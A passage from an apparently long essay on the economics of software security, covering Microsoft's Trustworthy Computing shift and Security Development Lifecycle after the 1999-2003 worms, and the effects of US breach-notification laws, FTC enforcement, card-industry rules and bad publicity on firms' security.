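The evidence against Netscape is less direct. Nobody traced a security flaw to the features it added late to beat Microsoft. A competent outside reviewer would probably have noticed the guessable keys, but Netscape may have refused a review for reasons other than the race.

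None of this shows how much neglect there would have been without the race. A better test would compare the number of serious flaws at release in products that one company released in the same year, some in contested markets and some not. It would also have to account for attackers and researchers looking harder at popular products. Neither Arora's group nor Jo attempted this, and patch times are not a substitute.

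Competition probably made security worse at some firms, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause. The same kinds of flaws existed before the platform races began, and Microsoft neglected security in products that already dominated their markets. Poorly informed customers and weak liability explain more of the cases, including some where firms had no strong competitors.

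## What made Microsoft change course, and did it work?

If Microsoft neglected security mainly because customers could not judge it and the law did not hold sellers liable, its priorities should have shifted once customers noticed the damage. Six outbreaks between 1999 and 2003 made the damage hard to miss. Melissa and ILOVEYOU came first. Code Red and Nimda then attacked Microsoft's web server in July and September 2001, Slammer hit its database software in January 2003, and Blaster reached home and office PCs that August.

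Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 computers infected by the Code Red worm in under 14 hours (*Code-Red*). Slammer reached only about 75,000, but it spread much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red had taken about 37 minutes to double. An administrator who waited for news of an attack before installing a patch might still have been in time in 2001, but not in 2003.

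Microsoft had published patches before each of the last four outbreaks. Melissa and ILOVEYOU had spread without exploiting a software flaw. The table shows how far in advance Microsoft released each patch, along with cost estimates from two consulting firms, Computer Economics and Mi2g, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* collected in 2004.

| Outbreak | Notice from an earlier patch | Computer Economics | Mi2g |
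|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa, 1999 | No flaw to patch | $1.10 billion | $1.11 billion |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | No flaw to patch | $8.75 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Code Red, 2001 | About a month | $2.75 billion | $2.62 billion |
| Nimda, 2001 | Months | $1.50 billion | $0.68 billion |
| Slammer, 2003 | Six months | $1.25 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Blaster, 2003 | Under four weeks | No figure | No figure |

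The Congressional Research Service considered such estimates anecdotal rather than statistical. Both firms sold security services, and neither disclosed its methods for outsiders to check. One firm put the cost of SoBig, a 2003 email worm, at $1.10 billion, and the other put it at $30.91 billion. Their identical figures for ILOVEYOU may only mean that one firm borrowed from the other. A survey of 19 research universities is smaller but easier to interpret. It found that they spent an average of about $300,000 each over five weeks cleaning up after Blaster and its variants.

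Customers paid nearly all of these costs. Patches helped them less than the "sell first, fix later" model implies, because somebody has to install each one on every machine. The US Air Force was spending more on patching than on the software itself, according to SC Media's *How to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m*.

### Two weak starts and a memo

Microsoft launched two security programmes in 2001 before the one that worked. The first, the Secure Windows Initiative, began with two or three people who were supposed to review all the code in Windows. Steve Lipner, who took it over, called this "a completely naive approach" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. The team switched to training and taught more than 3,000 product developers in a year, according to Microsoft's *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative*. The second programme, which followed the worms that autumn, helped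 customers install patches and tighten their settings. Fisher's *Gates* (2002) reported that after each promise the company had gone back to putting ease of use first.

Outside pressure grew after Nimda. Gartner, a consulting firm that many large companies relied on, told companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to look immediately at alternatives to IIS, Microsoft's web server. Within weeks, Microsoft's Windows division was reviewing its security programmes and holding conference calls with important customers around the world, according to Cherry's *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (2001).

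Then, in December, researchers found a flaw in Windows XP, which Microsoft had just launched as its safest operating system ever. The flaw, in a feature that connected devices automatically, let an attacker take over a PC through the internet. The FBI warned the public about it. Jim Allchin, who ran the operating systems business, said this flaw "was what put me over the edge" (Markoff, 2002, *Microsoft Makes Software Safety a Top Goal*).

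Gates sent his memo to all full-time employees on 15 January 2002. Besides ordering them to put security ahead of features, he asked for software as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. He gave several reasons, in the text that The Register printed:

- The September 11 attacks and the year's publicised viruses had shown how important it was to protect critical systems.
- A flaw in any one product now damaged customers' opinion of the whole company.
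- Some customers were holding back. He described a company that moved slowly into online business because "today's platforms don't make the grade".
- People would not use .NET, Microsoft's new plan for programs that share functions and data over the internet, unless they trusted it.

Gates gave the most space to .NET, and wrote that making it trustworthy was "more important than any other part of our work", so the memo also promoted a product that Microsoft was about to launch. He did not mention the harm hijacked PCs had done to people who had never bought anything from Microsoft, and he named no rival with safer software. He mentioned Linux and Unix only as other systems in which people kept finding flaws. Most of his reasons concerned Microsoft's own prospects. In terms of the earlier definition of underinvestment, the memo reads more like a recognition that Microsoft's own share of the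 harm (*F*) had grown than a decision to count the total harm (*H*).

### Stopping work on Windows

The method came from the .NET team, which had stopped adding features in late 2001 and worked only on security until it was satisfied. Lipner and his colleagues wanted to do the same for Windows Server 2003, which was nearly complete. He recalled that "we couldn't think of anything better".

Markoff reported a plan to stop work on new operating systems for the whole of February and retrain 7,000 programmers. Gates told customers in July, in *Trustworthy Computing* (2002), that the pause had involved more than 8,500 engineers, taken nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost more than $100 million. In Route Fifty's *Microsoft wants software to be 'public utility'* (2002), Mike Nash, who ran the security business, gave larger figures of 11,000 programmers and ten weeks, perhaps because he counted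 other divisions. Gates's cost figure comes to about $12,000 an engineer, roughly two months' pay, so it probably leaves out any sales Microsoft lost by finishing the server late.

Microsoft began with training sessions that filled a 950-seat room twice a day for five days, according to Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security*. Teams then worked out how someone might attack their part of Windows and reviewed one another's code. Every team also had to justify the features it left switched on. In a press report that Information Security News circulated that February, Michael Howard, one of the engineers leading the effort, said managers were asked whether 90 percent of their users used a feature. If not, they needed a good reason to turn it on for everybody.

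Lipner later described the stop as chaotic. He called the methods for predicting attacks "immature and pretty awful" and said the instructors knew barely more than the people they were teaching. He thought one of the biggest mistakes was trying to teach every developer to break into software, since most would never be good at it.

Windows Server 2003 came out in April 2003, later than planned. Its web server was off by default, unlike the one in Windows 2000. Microsoft had also decided to put security ahead of keeping older programs working, Galli reported in *At Microsoft, Security Trumps App Compatibility* (2002). That was a sharper break with the past than the delay, since Microsoft had long courted developers and was now willing to annoy them. It could probably take that risk because developers who wanted to reach PC users had almost nowhere else to go.

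### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft could not halt Windows development every time it needed to look for flaws, so it spread the work across the whole development process. In 2004 Lipner's team asked senior managers to make the result, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), compulsory. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, said they were going to do it and weren't going to discuss it any more. The rules took effect on 1 July 2004. They covered software that handled personal information, that organisations used, or that connected to the internet, but exempted games for very young children. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) estimates that they applied to about 90 percent of products.

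*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the steps in Microsoft's process. At the start, a central security team assigns the product an adviser, who stays with it until release. While designing each component, the product team does threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker might want, how they could reach it, and how likely and harmful each attack would be, and then choosing defences. For an email program, the list would include the user's address book, and one way to reach it would be a script attached to a message, which is how ILOVEYOU spread. The team also keeps track of every part of the program that outsiders can reach, and questions anything that adds to it. Features that few people need are off by default.

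While writing the code, programmers avoid commands that often lead to buffer overflows, and automatic tools scan their work for common mistakes. Testers also use fuzzing, feeding a program malformed data to see whether it breaks. Tools miss some errors, so people review the code as well. When the product is complete and customers are trying it out, the whole team spends a period on security alone and goes back over code from earlier versions. This step began with the 2002 stop, which happened to come at that point in the server's schedule, and Microsoft decided that the timing was good.

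The Final Security Review comes two to six months before the product is finished, and no product covered by the rules may ship without one. The central team interviews the developers, rechecks bugs they had dismissed as harmless, and tests the product against attacks on similar software. For a major version, the team also tries to break in. If the reviewers find a pattern of flaws, the developers have to return to the earlier step that should have prevented them, not just fix the examples found.

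The review gave Microsoft a way to hold back a release, but Lipner and Howard do not describe a veto for the security team. They say the review shows developers and top management how well the product would withstand attack. Executives therefore had the power to delay a release, and delays depended on their willingness to use it. The reviewers were still more independent than the developers because, although they worked for Microsoft, they did not work for the manager whose deadline was at stake.

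Network World reported in 2004 that Microsoft had only about a dozen such specialists for some 20,000 software engineers. Microsoft deliberately left most of the work to the product teams, whose engineers had to take training every year. After release, staff investigated the cause of each reported flaw and updated the tools or training to catch similar ones.

### Did the flaws become rarer?

A security bulletin is Microsoft's public notice of a flaw and its fix. In early 2004 Microsoft published bulletin counts for three products over equal periods. The Windows counts cover only bulletins Microsoft rated critical or important.

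| Product | Period compared | Without the new process | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server against Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months each | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months each | 7 | 1 |

Microsoft reviewed the security of SQL Server, its database software, and Exchange, which runs companies' email, as it had for Windows. After each review, it released a service pack, a free bundle of repairs.

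The improvement in Windows looks smaller in later figures. In March 2005, Naraine reported 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Server 2003, a drop of 61 percent, compared with 78 percent in the earlier figures. The web server did best. The new version needed only one bulletin in its first two years, for a component that was off by default.

Lipner and Howard themselves thought it too early for conclusive claims, and bulletin counts have several weaknesses. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and Microsoft decided how to group them. Outsiders find more flaws in software that many people use, and few customers had Server 2003 at first. A columnist in MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003) expected the new generation of servers to take several years to make up even half of those in use. In the SQL Server and Exchange comparisons, both products had already been on sale for some time.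 If researchers find the easiest flaws first, reports will fall as a product ages, whether or not anybody reviews it. The Windows comparison avoids this problem because both counts start at release.

The 320 days also ended at a convenient time for Microsoft, a few weeks before it disclosed 14 flaws in its Windows products, including Server 2003, in a single week in April 2004. The flaw that Blaster exploited was also in Server 2003, so the engineers who reviewed the Windows code in 2002 had missed it. Lohr (2003) reported in *To Fix Software Flaws, Microsoft Invites Attack* that Microsoft had to patch the same kind of flaw in the same feature again in September 2003.

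The security researcher Dan Kaminsky fuzzed different versions of Microsoft Office and, according to Lipner, found nearly a hundred bugs in Office 2003 but seven in Office 2010. Using the same method on both versions removes the effect of popularity on the bug count. However, by the time of Office 2010 Microsoft was fuzzing its own products, and had presumably removed the bugs that this method finds best.

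The other test is Windows XP, which Microsoft had released before the memo and so had to improve on customers' machines. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned on XP's existing firewall, which blocks uninvited connections from the internet. The firewall had been off by default when Blaster arrived through such connections. While preparing the update, Microsoft's engineers checked whether each flaw newly reported in older versions of Windows also affected it. Lipner and Howard wrote, without giving a figure, that changes already planned would have eliminated a significant number of these flaws, which outside researchers had found without knowing about the changes. This is good evidence that the work protected against flaws Microsoft didn't yet know about.

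Harm did not fall quickly, even though new products had fewer flaws. Computer Economics put the worldwide cost of major viruses at $13.2 billion in 2001, $11.1 billion in 2002 and $12.5 billion in 2003. These estimates are flawed, but they are comparable because one firm produced them using one method. Most people were still running older software. A year after Blaster appeared, researchers monitoring a block of unused internet addresses recorded attempts to spread the worm from more than 200,000 addresses in two months.

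Whether the effort paid for itself is also uncertain. Lipner and Howard wrote that the benefits to Microsoft, such as fewer patches and happier customers, outweighed the costs. If so, the company had earlier been spending too little on security even by its own financial interests, unless the threat had since grown enough to justify the increase. A Microsoft employee told a writer at CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, that responding to a major flaw often cost close to $1 million, though the writer could not confirm the figure. At that price, the 47 fewer bulletins shown in the table would have saved Microsoft about $47 million, less than half the cost of the 2002 stop. To break even, Microsoft would have needed the rest from customers who stayed or bought more.

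### Why 2002?

The motive with the best written evidence is the fear that poor security would hurt .NET, which Gates gave as a reason in his memo to staff. The day before the memo, John Pescatore, the Gartner analyst behind the advice on IIS, made the same point in the Los Angeles Times article *Security Flaws May Be Pitfall for Microsoft*. Microsoft was betting the company on online services, he said, and "if you don't trust Microsoft, you won't use .Net". Microsoft was in another platform race, like the one that had produced ActiveX, but by 2002 the buyers it wanted were companies that had just spent weeks cleaning up after worms.

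Pressure from large customers is nearly as well documented. In October 2001, John Gilligan, then the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, urged government agencies to demand safer software and pay extra for it, according to Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* (2001). A Route Fifty columnist thought the idea might catch on if the slowing economy made software firms less eager to be first to market. Gilligan became chief information officer the next month, with a budget of $6 billion a year. He told Microsoft's senior executives that the Air Force would buy from whoever offered better security, Acohido's *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (2002) reported in March. Lipner replied, "Message received".

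The Air Force could not easily threaten to leave Microsoft. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on the United States Air Force Computing Plans* (2004) quotes a news report that the Air Force had considered open-source software, which anyone may use and modify without paying for a licence, but found the cost of switching too high. It later signed a contract with Microsoft worth about $500 million, covering some 525,000 computers, and made security its main demand. A big enough customer could press Microsoft effectively even if it couldn't leave, but home users had no such influence.

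Microsoft's finances offer some evidence that it lost business because of security problems, but that evidence dates from after it changed course. *Security Dampens Microsoft Deals* (Galli, 2003) reports that in October 2003 the company's chief financial officer, John Connors, said security concerns had distracted customers and sales staff from closing deals. The money customers had paid in advance for future software and services fell by $768 million that quarter. Connors also blamed an over-optimistic forecast, a reorganisation of Microsoft's resellers and weak corporate spending, and did not say how much each had contributed. Blaster's effect on sales can't explain the earlier memo, but it may help explain why Microsoft made the SDL compulsory the following year.

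Competition mattered most in web servers, where Apache, a free rival, had about twice Microsoft's market share. Even before Code Red, one insurer was charging clients up to 15 percent more if they used IIS, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. In an account Microsoft published in 2022, Howard recalled that the worms had led some customers to reconsider IIS. The order of the repairs fits this explanation. Microsoft turned off risky features in 2003 in its server software, where customers could switch to a rival, while owners of home PCs waited until August 2004. However, the server version was the one in development when the stop began, so the order could be a coincidence.

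Advice from insiders explains how Microsoft changed better than it explains the timing. In December 2001, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and gave him a copy of his book on writing secure code. Gates said he had read it by the following Monday. Craig Mundie, the chief technology officer, already had a plan for the whole company, and the .NET team had shown that stopping work was possible. But specialists had been pressing for change for years. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, thought this third attempt in a year had a better chance because it came from the top and covered every product group. The people who led the effort may also overstate their own part in their accounts of it.

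September 11 probably strengthened a decision Microsoft was already moving toward. Mundie told Markoff that his planners had begun work that summer, and that the attacks then made computer security a national policy issue.

There is no direct evidence that Microsoft acted because its dominance made the delay safe, as Geer and his co-authors believed. No executive gave that as a reason, and none was likely to while the antitrust case was still in court. But dominance must have made the decision easier. If Netscape had stopped development for two months in 1998, Microsoft could have used the time to take its users, whereas PC owners in 2002 had few other systems to move to while Microsoft's engineers worked on security.

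## What did laws, card-industry rules and bad publicity add?

Microsoft's large customers knew what the worms had cost them and could complain to its executives, but people whose card numbers had leaked from a shop's database usually didn't know about it. Until July 2003, no general American law required the shop to tell them. Between 2002 and 2006, state legislators, a federal agency and the card networks all tried to make firms bear more of the harm from such leaks. Bad publicity also added some pressure.

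### A duty to tell customers

California passed the first breach-notification law partly by accident. A bill was already before the legislature when somebody broke into a state data centre holding personal information on state employees, including the legislators. The managers took two months to tell those employees. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) recounts that the bill then passed by 78 votes to none and took effect on 1 July 2003. Joe Simitian, one of the bill's sponsors, also credited "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

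The law protects Californians wherever the business holding their data has its offices. If an outsider obtains a customer's name together with, for example, a Social Security or bank account number, the business must promptly tell that customer. A business that fails to do so risks lawsuits with no cap on damages.

Simitian wanted people at risk to be able to protect themselves, and he wanted to give database holders a reason to improve their security. A customer who cancels a card in time reduces the total harm (*H*). The letters, call centres and free credit monitoring that follow a breach increase the part of the harm that the firm bears (*F*).

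The first big test came from ChoicePoint, a data broker that sold personal information, such as credit histories, to more than 50,000 businesses. Thieves opened accounts by posing as small businesses, which gave them access to the records of more than 163,000 people without having to break any software. ChoicePoint discovered this more than four months before it told the public in February 2005, according to Fox News' *ChoicePoint to Pay $15M in Customer Data Theft Settlement*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that ChoicePoint had approved applicants who gave commercial mail drops as their business addresses, and that it had failed to tighten its checks after receiving subpoenas that pointed to fraud going back to 2001.

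At the time only California's law required a firm like ChoicePoint to notify anyone of a breach. Legislators elsewhere reacted by introducing bills in at least 35 states in 2005, and at least 23 states had passed one by 4 January 2006, according to a count that TeachPrivacy quoted. Nine states had a law in force by the end of 2005, 28 by the end of 2006 and 45 by the end of 2009. The last of the 50 states followed in 2018.

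The economists Lenard and Rubin argued that the laws were unnecessary because businesses already bore most of the cost of identity theft. One series of surveys put their share at about 90 percent. But the business that loses the money is often not the one that lost the data, as in the CD Universe theft. The legal scholar Fred Cate objected that a notification letter does too little if breaches cause harm and wastes money if they don't.

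### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

States adopted breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity-theft complaints made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009, counted by state for each half-year. Complaints nearly doubled across the country from 2002 to 2008, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made almost any law look like a failure. The study instead tested whether complaints grew more slowly in states that had adopted a law than in states that had not, allowing for differences in population, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. For example, if complaints rose from 1,000 to 1,200 in a state with a new law and from 1,000 to 1,270 in a similar state without one, the estimated effect of the law would be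 a reduction of about 5.5 percent.

An early version of their study put the reduction at 2 percent, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. A later draft put it at 5.7 percent, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 9.8 percent, and the published version put it at 6.1 percent.

Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that the states with the worst identity theft passed their laws first, which would have made the comparison misleading. The time from a bill's filing to its signature ranged from less than a month to almost two years, and Simitian's account suggests that chance played a considerable part.

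Other details in the draft make the result harder to interpret. Strict laws did no better than weak ones. The effect was clearest about a year after a state adopted its law, and there was no reliable effect after eighteen months. If firms had made lasting improvements to their security, the effect would not have faded so fast. The researchers suggested that people might have been more careful for a while and then started ignoring the letters. Fewer than one in ten people affected by the ChoicePoint breach accepted the company's offer of free credit monitoring.

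The effect also seems surprisingly large, given that many people ignored the letters. The complaints covered every kind of identity theft, including theft that began with a lost wallet. The study's highest estimate is that 35 percent of cases came from information that businesses controlled. If the laws removed 5.7 percent of all complaints, they must have prevented about a sixth of the thefts that began with a business, or more if the true share is below 35 percent.

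Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024) extended the comparison to all fifty states over about twenty years. It compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states whose combined complaints had followed a similar path before the law. Requiring firms to tell customers about breaches reduced complaints by about 3 to 5 percent. Requiring them to tell a state regulator as well reduced complaints by about 10 percent. Laws that made firms report even low-risk breaches were associated with about 5 percent more complaints, perhaps only because people who receive a worrying letter are more likely to complain.

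A breach notification law could help customers protect themselves without making companies more careful. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found that neither the number nor the size of breaches fell after states passed their laws. But breach counts are a poor test of whether firms became more careful, because the laws also reveal breaches that would have stayed hidden. If firms had half as many breaches but reported twice the share of them, the count would stay the same.

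Murciano-Goroff avoided this problem by looking at what firms did, using the Internet Archive's records of which version of web-server software each site ran. He compared Californian firms with firms elsewhere that served mostly local customers, such as restaurants and nursing homes, since those were unlikely to hold data on Californians. After the law, the Californian firms ran software that was 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of roughly ten days. He estimated that a busy health-care website in 2017 had a 1.0 percent yearly chance of a publicised break-in with month-old software and a 1.4 percent chance with year-old software, so a ten-day difference would hardly change the risk.

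Firms may have responded in other ways. Many of the laws excuse a firm from notifying anyone if the stolen data was encrypted, and Miller and Tucker (2011), as described by Murciano-Goroff, found that hospitals in states with such laws encrypted more of their data. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* also reports that firms became more likely to increase their cybersecurity investment after the laws. But the encryption exemption can also let firms stay silent about breaches, and Kesari found about 10 percent fewer complaints in states that closed it.

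The response may have been modest because the sums were small. ChoicePoint paid about $26 million in fines and fees, or about $160 for each person affected. A firm that faced a 1 percent chance of such a loss each year would have reason to spend at most $260,000 a year to remove the risk. Larger breaches could cost much less per person. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million for a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record. A year later, its quarterly profit was up 47 percent.

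### The FTC and Microsoft Passport

The FTC used its existing power to act against deceptive business practices, without waiting for new laws. A company that promised to protect its customers' data and then failed to do so had arguably deceived them.

The FTC's case against the drug company Eli Lilly shows that even a small failure could lead to action. Lilly's website about the antidepressant Prozac offered users email reminders to take their medication. In June 2001 an employee wrote a program to tell all 669 subscribers that the service was ending, and the message showed every subscriber the addresses of all the others. According to the FTC, the employee had never written such a program before, and nobody experienced had checked it. ClickZ's *States Settle With Eli Lilly on Data Gaffe* reports that Lilly agreed in January 2002 to set up a security programme and review it in writing every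 year, under an order that lasts 20 years.

The Passport case concerned a much larger service. Besides the single sign-in that Anderson had criticised, Microsoft offered Passport Wallet and Kids Passport. Wallet stored customers' card numbers and addresses for use at participating shops, and Kids Passport was supposed to let parents control what information websites collected about their children. In July 2001 a coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the FTC. CBS News reported that Microsoft called the complaint "replete with factual errors, misrepresentations and speculations".

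In August 2002 the FTC announced a settlement. It alleged that Microsoft had made four false claims:

- It took reasonable measures to protect the personal information in Passport and Passport Wallet.
- Buying with Passport Wallet was safer than buying from the same shop without it. Most customers got identical security either way.
- Passport collected only the information that its privacy policy described. In fact it also kept a record, for a limited time, of the sites each user had signed in to.
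- Kids Passport gave parents control over what participating sites could collect.

The FTC acted against Passport even though nobody had shown that a thief had ever broken into it. The agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, said that "even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act". By contrast, under the liability rules for card fraud, a firm paid only after fraud had occurred, if it paid at all.

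Microsoft paid no fine in the settlement and admitted no wrongdoing. The order required it to put somebody in charge of security for Passport, list the risks, build and test safeguards against them, and adjust those safeguards as conditions changed. An independent professional had to certify the security programme within a year and then every two years. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2002) explains that the order would lapse after 20 years, with some exceptions. Each violation could bring a penalty of $11,000. In CRN's *Microsoft Ordered To Boost Passport Security, Privacy*, a Microsoft lawyer said the company would "work to meet and exceed that bar".

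Anderson's complaint about the Common Criteria also applies to the FTC's order, since Microsoft would hire its own assessor. EPIC asked the FTC to make the assessor's reports public, because customers could not otherwise judge Microsoft's promises. It also pointed out that Truste, which certifies privacy policies, had approved Microsoft's policy during the investigation. The order covered only Passport and similar services, so it did not directly improve the security of Windows or Internet Explorer.

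ChoicePoint's experience is another reason to doubt how much outside audits achieve. Its 2006 settlement with the FTC included a $10 million penalty, then the largest in the agency's history, and $5 million to compensate victims. It also required an independent audit every other year until 2026. The FTC later took action against the company again, over another breached database.

The FTC's case against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of 150 warehouse stores, went further than the others. BJ's had not broken a promise, so the FTC called the poor security itself an unfair practice. BJ's kept data from the magnetic stripes of its customers' cards for up to 30 days, in files that anyone could open with widely known default passwords. Criminals made counterfeit cards from the same data and bought millions of dollars' worth of goods. Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles Landmark Data Security Breach Case* (2005)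 describes the case as the first of its kind.

To prove a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it caused consumers substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid, and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighed the harm. This test is close to the definition of underinvestment because it counts the harm to customers. But the penalty BJ's accepted did not reflect that harm. The company agreed to 20 years of audits and paid no fine, and the Associated Press counted its case among only six recent ones.

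### How the card networks could punish a shop

The card networks could put pressure on firms more quickly. Shops that accept cards are bound by contract to the networks' rules, so the networks can fine a shop that breaks them without going to court, or stop it from taking cards. PayPal had already faced both threats over its charge-backs. Exclusion was a much worse threat than any fine the FTC could impose at the time, because an online shop that can't take cards loses almost all its business.

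The charge-back rules did little to protect stored card numbers. In December 2004 the card networks released the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a shared set of rules for storing and sending card data. According to Murciano-Goroff, it mainly affected financial institutions and payment processors at first.

Written rules did not guarantee compliance. BJ's had broken bank security rules by keeping stripe data it no longer needed, and nobody seems to have stopped it until the fraud came to light. The banks, which had reissued hundreds of thousands of cards, then tried to recover their money by suing BJ's and by using the banking system's own procedures. By May 2005 the outstanding claims came to about $13 million, according to the FTC. That was only about 0.2 percent of a year's sales, but there is no record of CD Universe facing anything comparable. In the BJ's case, someone had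 linked the counterfeit cards to a particular chain, which card issuers had found very hard to do in 1999.

The effect of the card standard is hard to measure because other pressures followed soon after it. ChoicePoint's disclosure came two months later and the BJ's settlement six months later, and most of the state laws took effect over the following two years. A shop that improved its security in 2006 could have been responding to the standard or to any of these.

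### What did bad publicity cost?

Researchers have mostly measured the cost of publicity with event studies, in which they estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the news and attribute the difference to the news. If shares that normally move with the market rise by 0.4 percent on a day when the market rises by 1 percent, the estimated loss is 0.6 percent. For a company worth $5 billion, that is $30 million.

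Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) found only limited evidence of an overall loss in market value after newspaper-reported breaches at American companies, but a clear loss when outsiders had gained access to confidential data. Romanosky and colleagues cite one estimate of the loss at 2.1 percent of the breached firm's market value (Cavusoglu and colleagues, 2004) and another at 0.6 percent on the day of disclosure, which did not last (Acquisti and colleagues, 2006). Telang and Wattal (2007) found that software makers' shares fell when somebody announced a vulnerability in their products, so publicity could lower the market value of a firm like Microsoft even when its customers paid for the damage.

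Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011), three of the four researchers behind the 2003 study, examined a longer period. This time, attacks that made a service unavailable did the most damage to share prices. They also found that breaches hurt share prices much less after September 2001 than before. They suggested that investors had read about many breaches that did companies little harm, and that firms had become better at recovering or customers less inclined to leave. If they were right, share prices were falling less after breaches just before new laws began to force firms to disclose them. The decline in the effect may not have lasted, since NYU's *Cyber-Attacks and Stock Market Activity* describes research that found significant effects on share prices for attacks between 2004 and 2016.

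An event study estimates *F* by measuring what investors expect a breach to cost the company. This estimate leaves out harm to cardholders and other shops unless investors expect the company to pay for it. Event studies also cover only companies with publicly traded shares, and a fall in share price that reverses within days costs long-term shareholders nothing.

Evidence from sales suggests that few customers left breached companies. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined 20 weeks of revenue from 302 stores of a retailer that had suffered a large breach and found no decline. Ko and Dorantes (2006) followed breached firms for a year and found that their sales rose more than other firms' sales, although their overall performance was worse. Tanimura and Wehrly, in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, found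 that companies that lost customers' data suffered no damage to their reputations on average, though those that lost employees' data did. They concluded that direct costs were the main deterrent.

These findings are evidence against the idea that breach laws work by shaming firms. They fit better with the idea that customers who learn of a breach cancel their cards but keep shopping with the firm, which helps the customers but gives the firm little reason to change. They also fit Kesari's finding that telling a regulator matters more than telling customers, since a regulator can investigate and fine a firm even if its customers stay loyal.

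### Publishing the flaw

Publicity about a software flaw may have had more effect than publicity about a breach, because it gave the software maker a deadline for fixing it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2005) studied flaws from the website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a centre that collects reports of flaws and works with software makers on them. Making a flaw public before a patch existed made the software maker 137 percent more likely to release one, and immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers also patched severe flaws sooner. They were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because those were less serious or because the centre had better contacts at the companies.

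A faster patch does not necessarily make customers safer. Suppose a software maker would take 60 days to fix a flaw reported to it privately. Publishing the flaw immediately would bring the patch on day 31, but every attacker could learn of the flaw on day 1. Publication would help customers if criminals already knew about the flaw, and probably harm them if nobody else had found it. The long-run benefit is easier to defend, because a firm that expects publication has a reason to find flaws before it releases its software.

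Companies that used the software responded to such news too. In July 2002, after the unexpected announcement of a security flaw in Apache, the most widely used web server, many firms switched to the newest version. The average age of the software that Murciano-Goroff tracked changed so suddenly and sharply that he began his analysis of the Californian law after that point, to keep the two effects apart. Unlike the law, which only set out what would happen after a breach, the announcement gave administrators a specific flaw to fix.

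Legislation also seems to have affected software makers. Temizkan and colleagues found that these companies patched faster under legislative pressure, and that they fixed flaws that let attackers read or alter data sooner than flaws that only made a system unavailable. Investors in the 2011 event study, however, reacted most to attacks that made a system unavailable. Software makers therefore do not seem to have set their priorities by share price alone, and the laws of the time mostly concerned exposed data.

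### Which came before the firms changed?

Bad publicity pushed companies to fix security problems before laws did. Netscape repaired its guessable keys within days of Goldberg's announcement in 1995, eight years before any breach-notification law took effect. The worms put the same pressure on Microsoft, on a much larger scale. Neither company needed a court or regulator to point out the problem, though both faced a threat to future sales as well as embarrassment.

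The FTC's influence on Microsoft is harder to judge. EPIC filed its complaint in July 2001, the month of Code Red, so the investigation was under way for the six months before Gates wrote his memo. Passport mattered to his plans for .NET, but he did not include the investigation among the reasons he gave his staff. By the time of the settlement, Microsoft had already ended its pause in Windows development. At most, the order could make it harder for the company to neglect Passport's security later.

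Breach-notification laws and the card standard came too late to start the changes at PayPal or Microsoft. PayPal had cut its fraud losses in 2000, and Microsoft made its development rules compulsory five months before the card networks released their standard. The laws and the standard mattered for thousands of other companies that held personal data and had no angry corporate customers to push them. Researchers have measured small effects at those companies, and much of the effect may come from customers protecting themselves.

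These cases also suggest that platform races were not the only cause of weak security. Lilly sold medicines, BJ's ran warehouse stores, and neither they nor ChoicePoint were trying to win a platform race when they exposed people's data. All three neglected simple precautions because doing so cost them almost nothing until somebody found out.

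## Did the improvement last when new races began?

Microsoft made its security rules compulsory in 2004, when it had no serious rival on PCs. A harder test began in 2014, when Satya Nadella became chief executive and staked the company on Azure, its business renting out computing power and storage over the internet, where Amazon was far ahead. Nick DiCola, a manager at Microsoft at the time, told ProPublica for a June 2024 investigation that product teams felt they had to win because customers "tend to buy that product forever". The same reasoning drove the platform races of the 1990s.

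### A flaw left open to win customers

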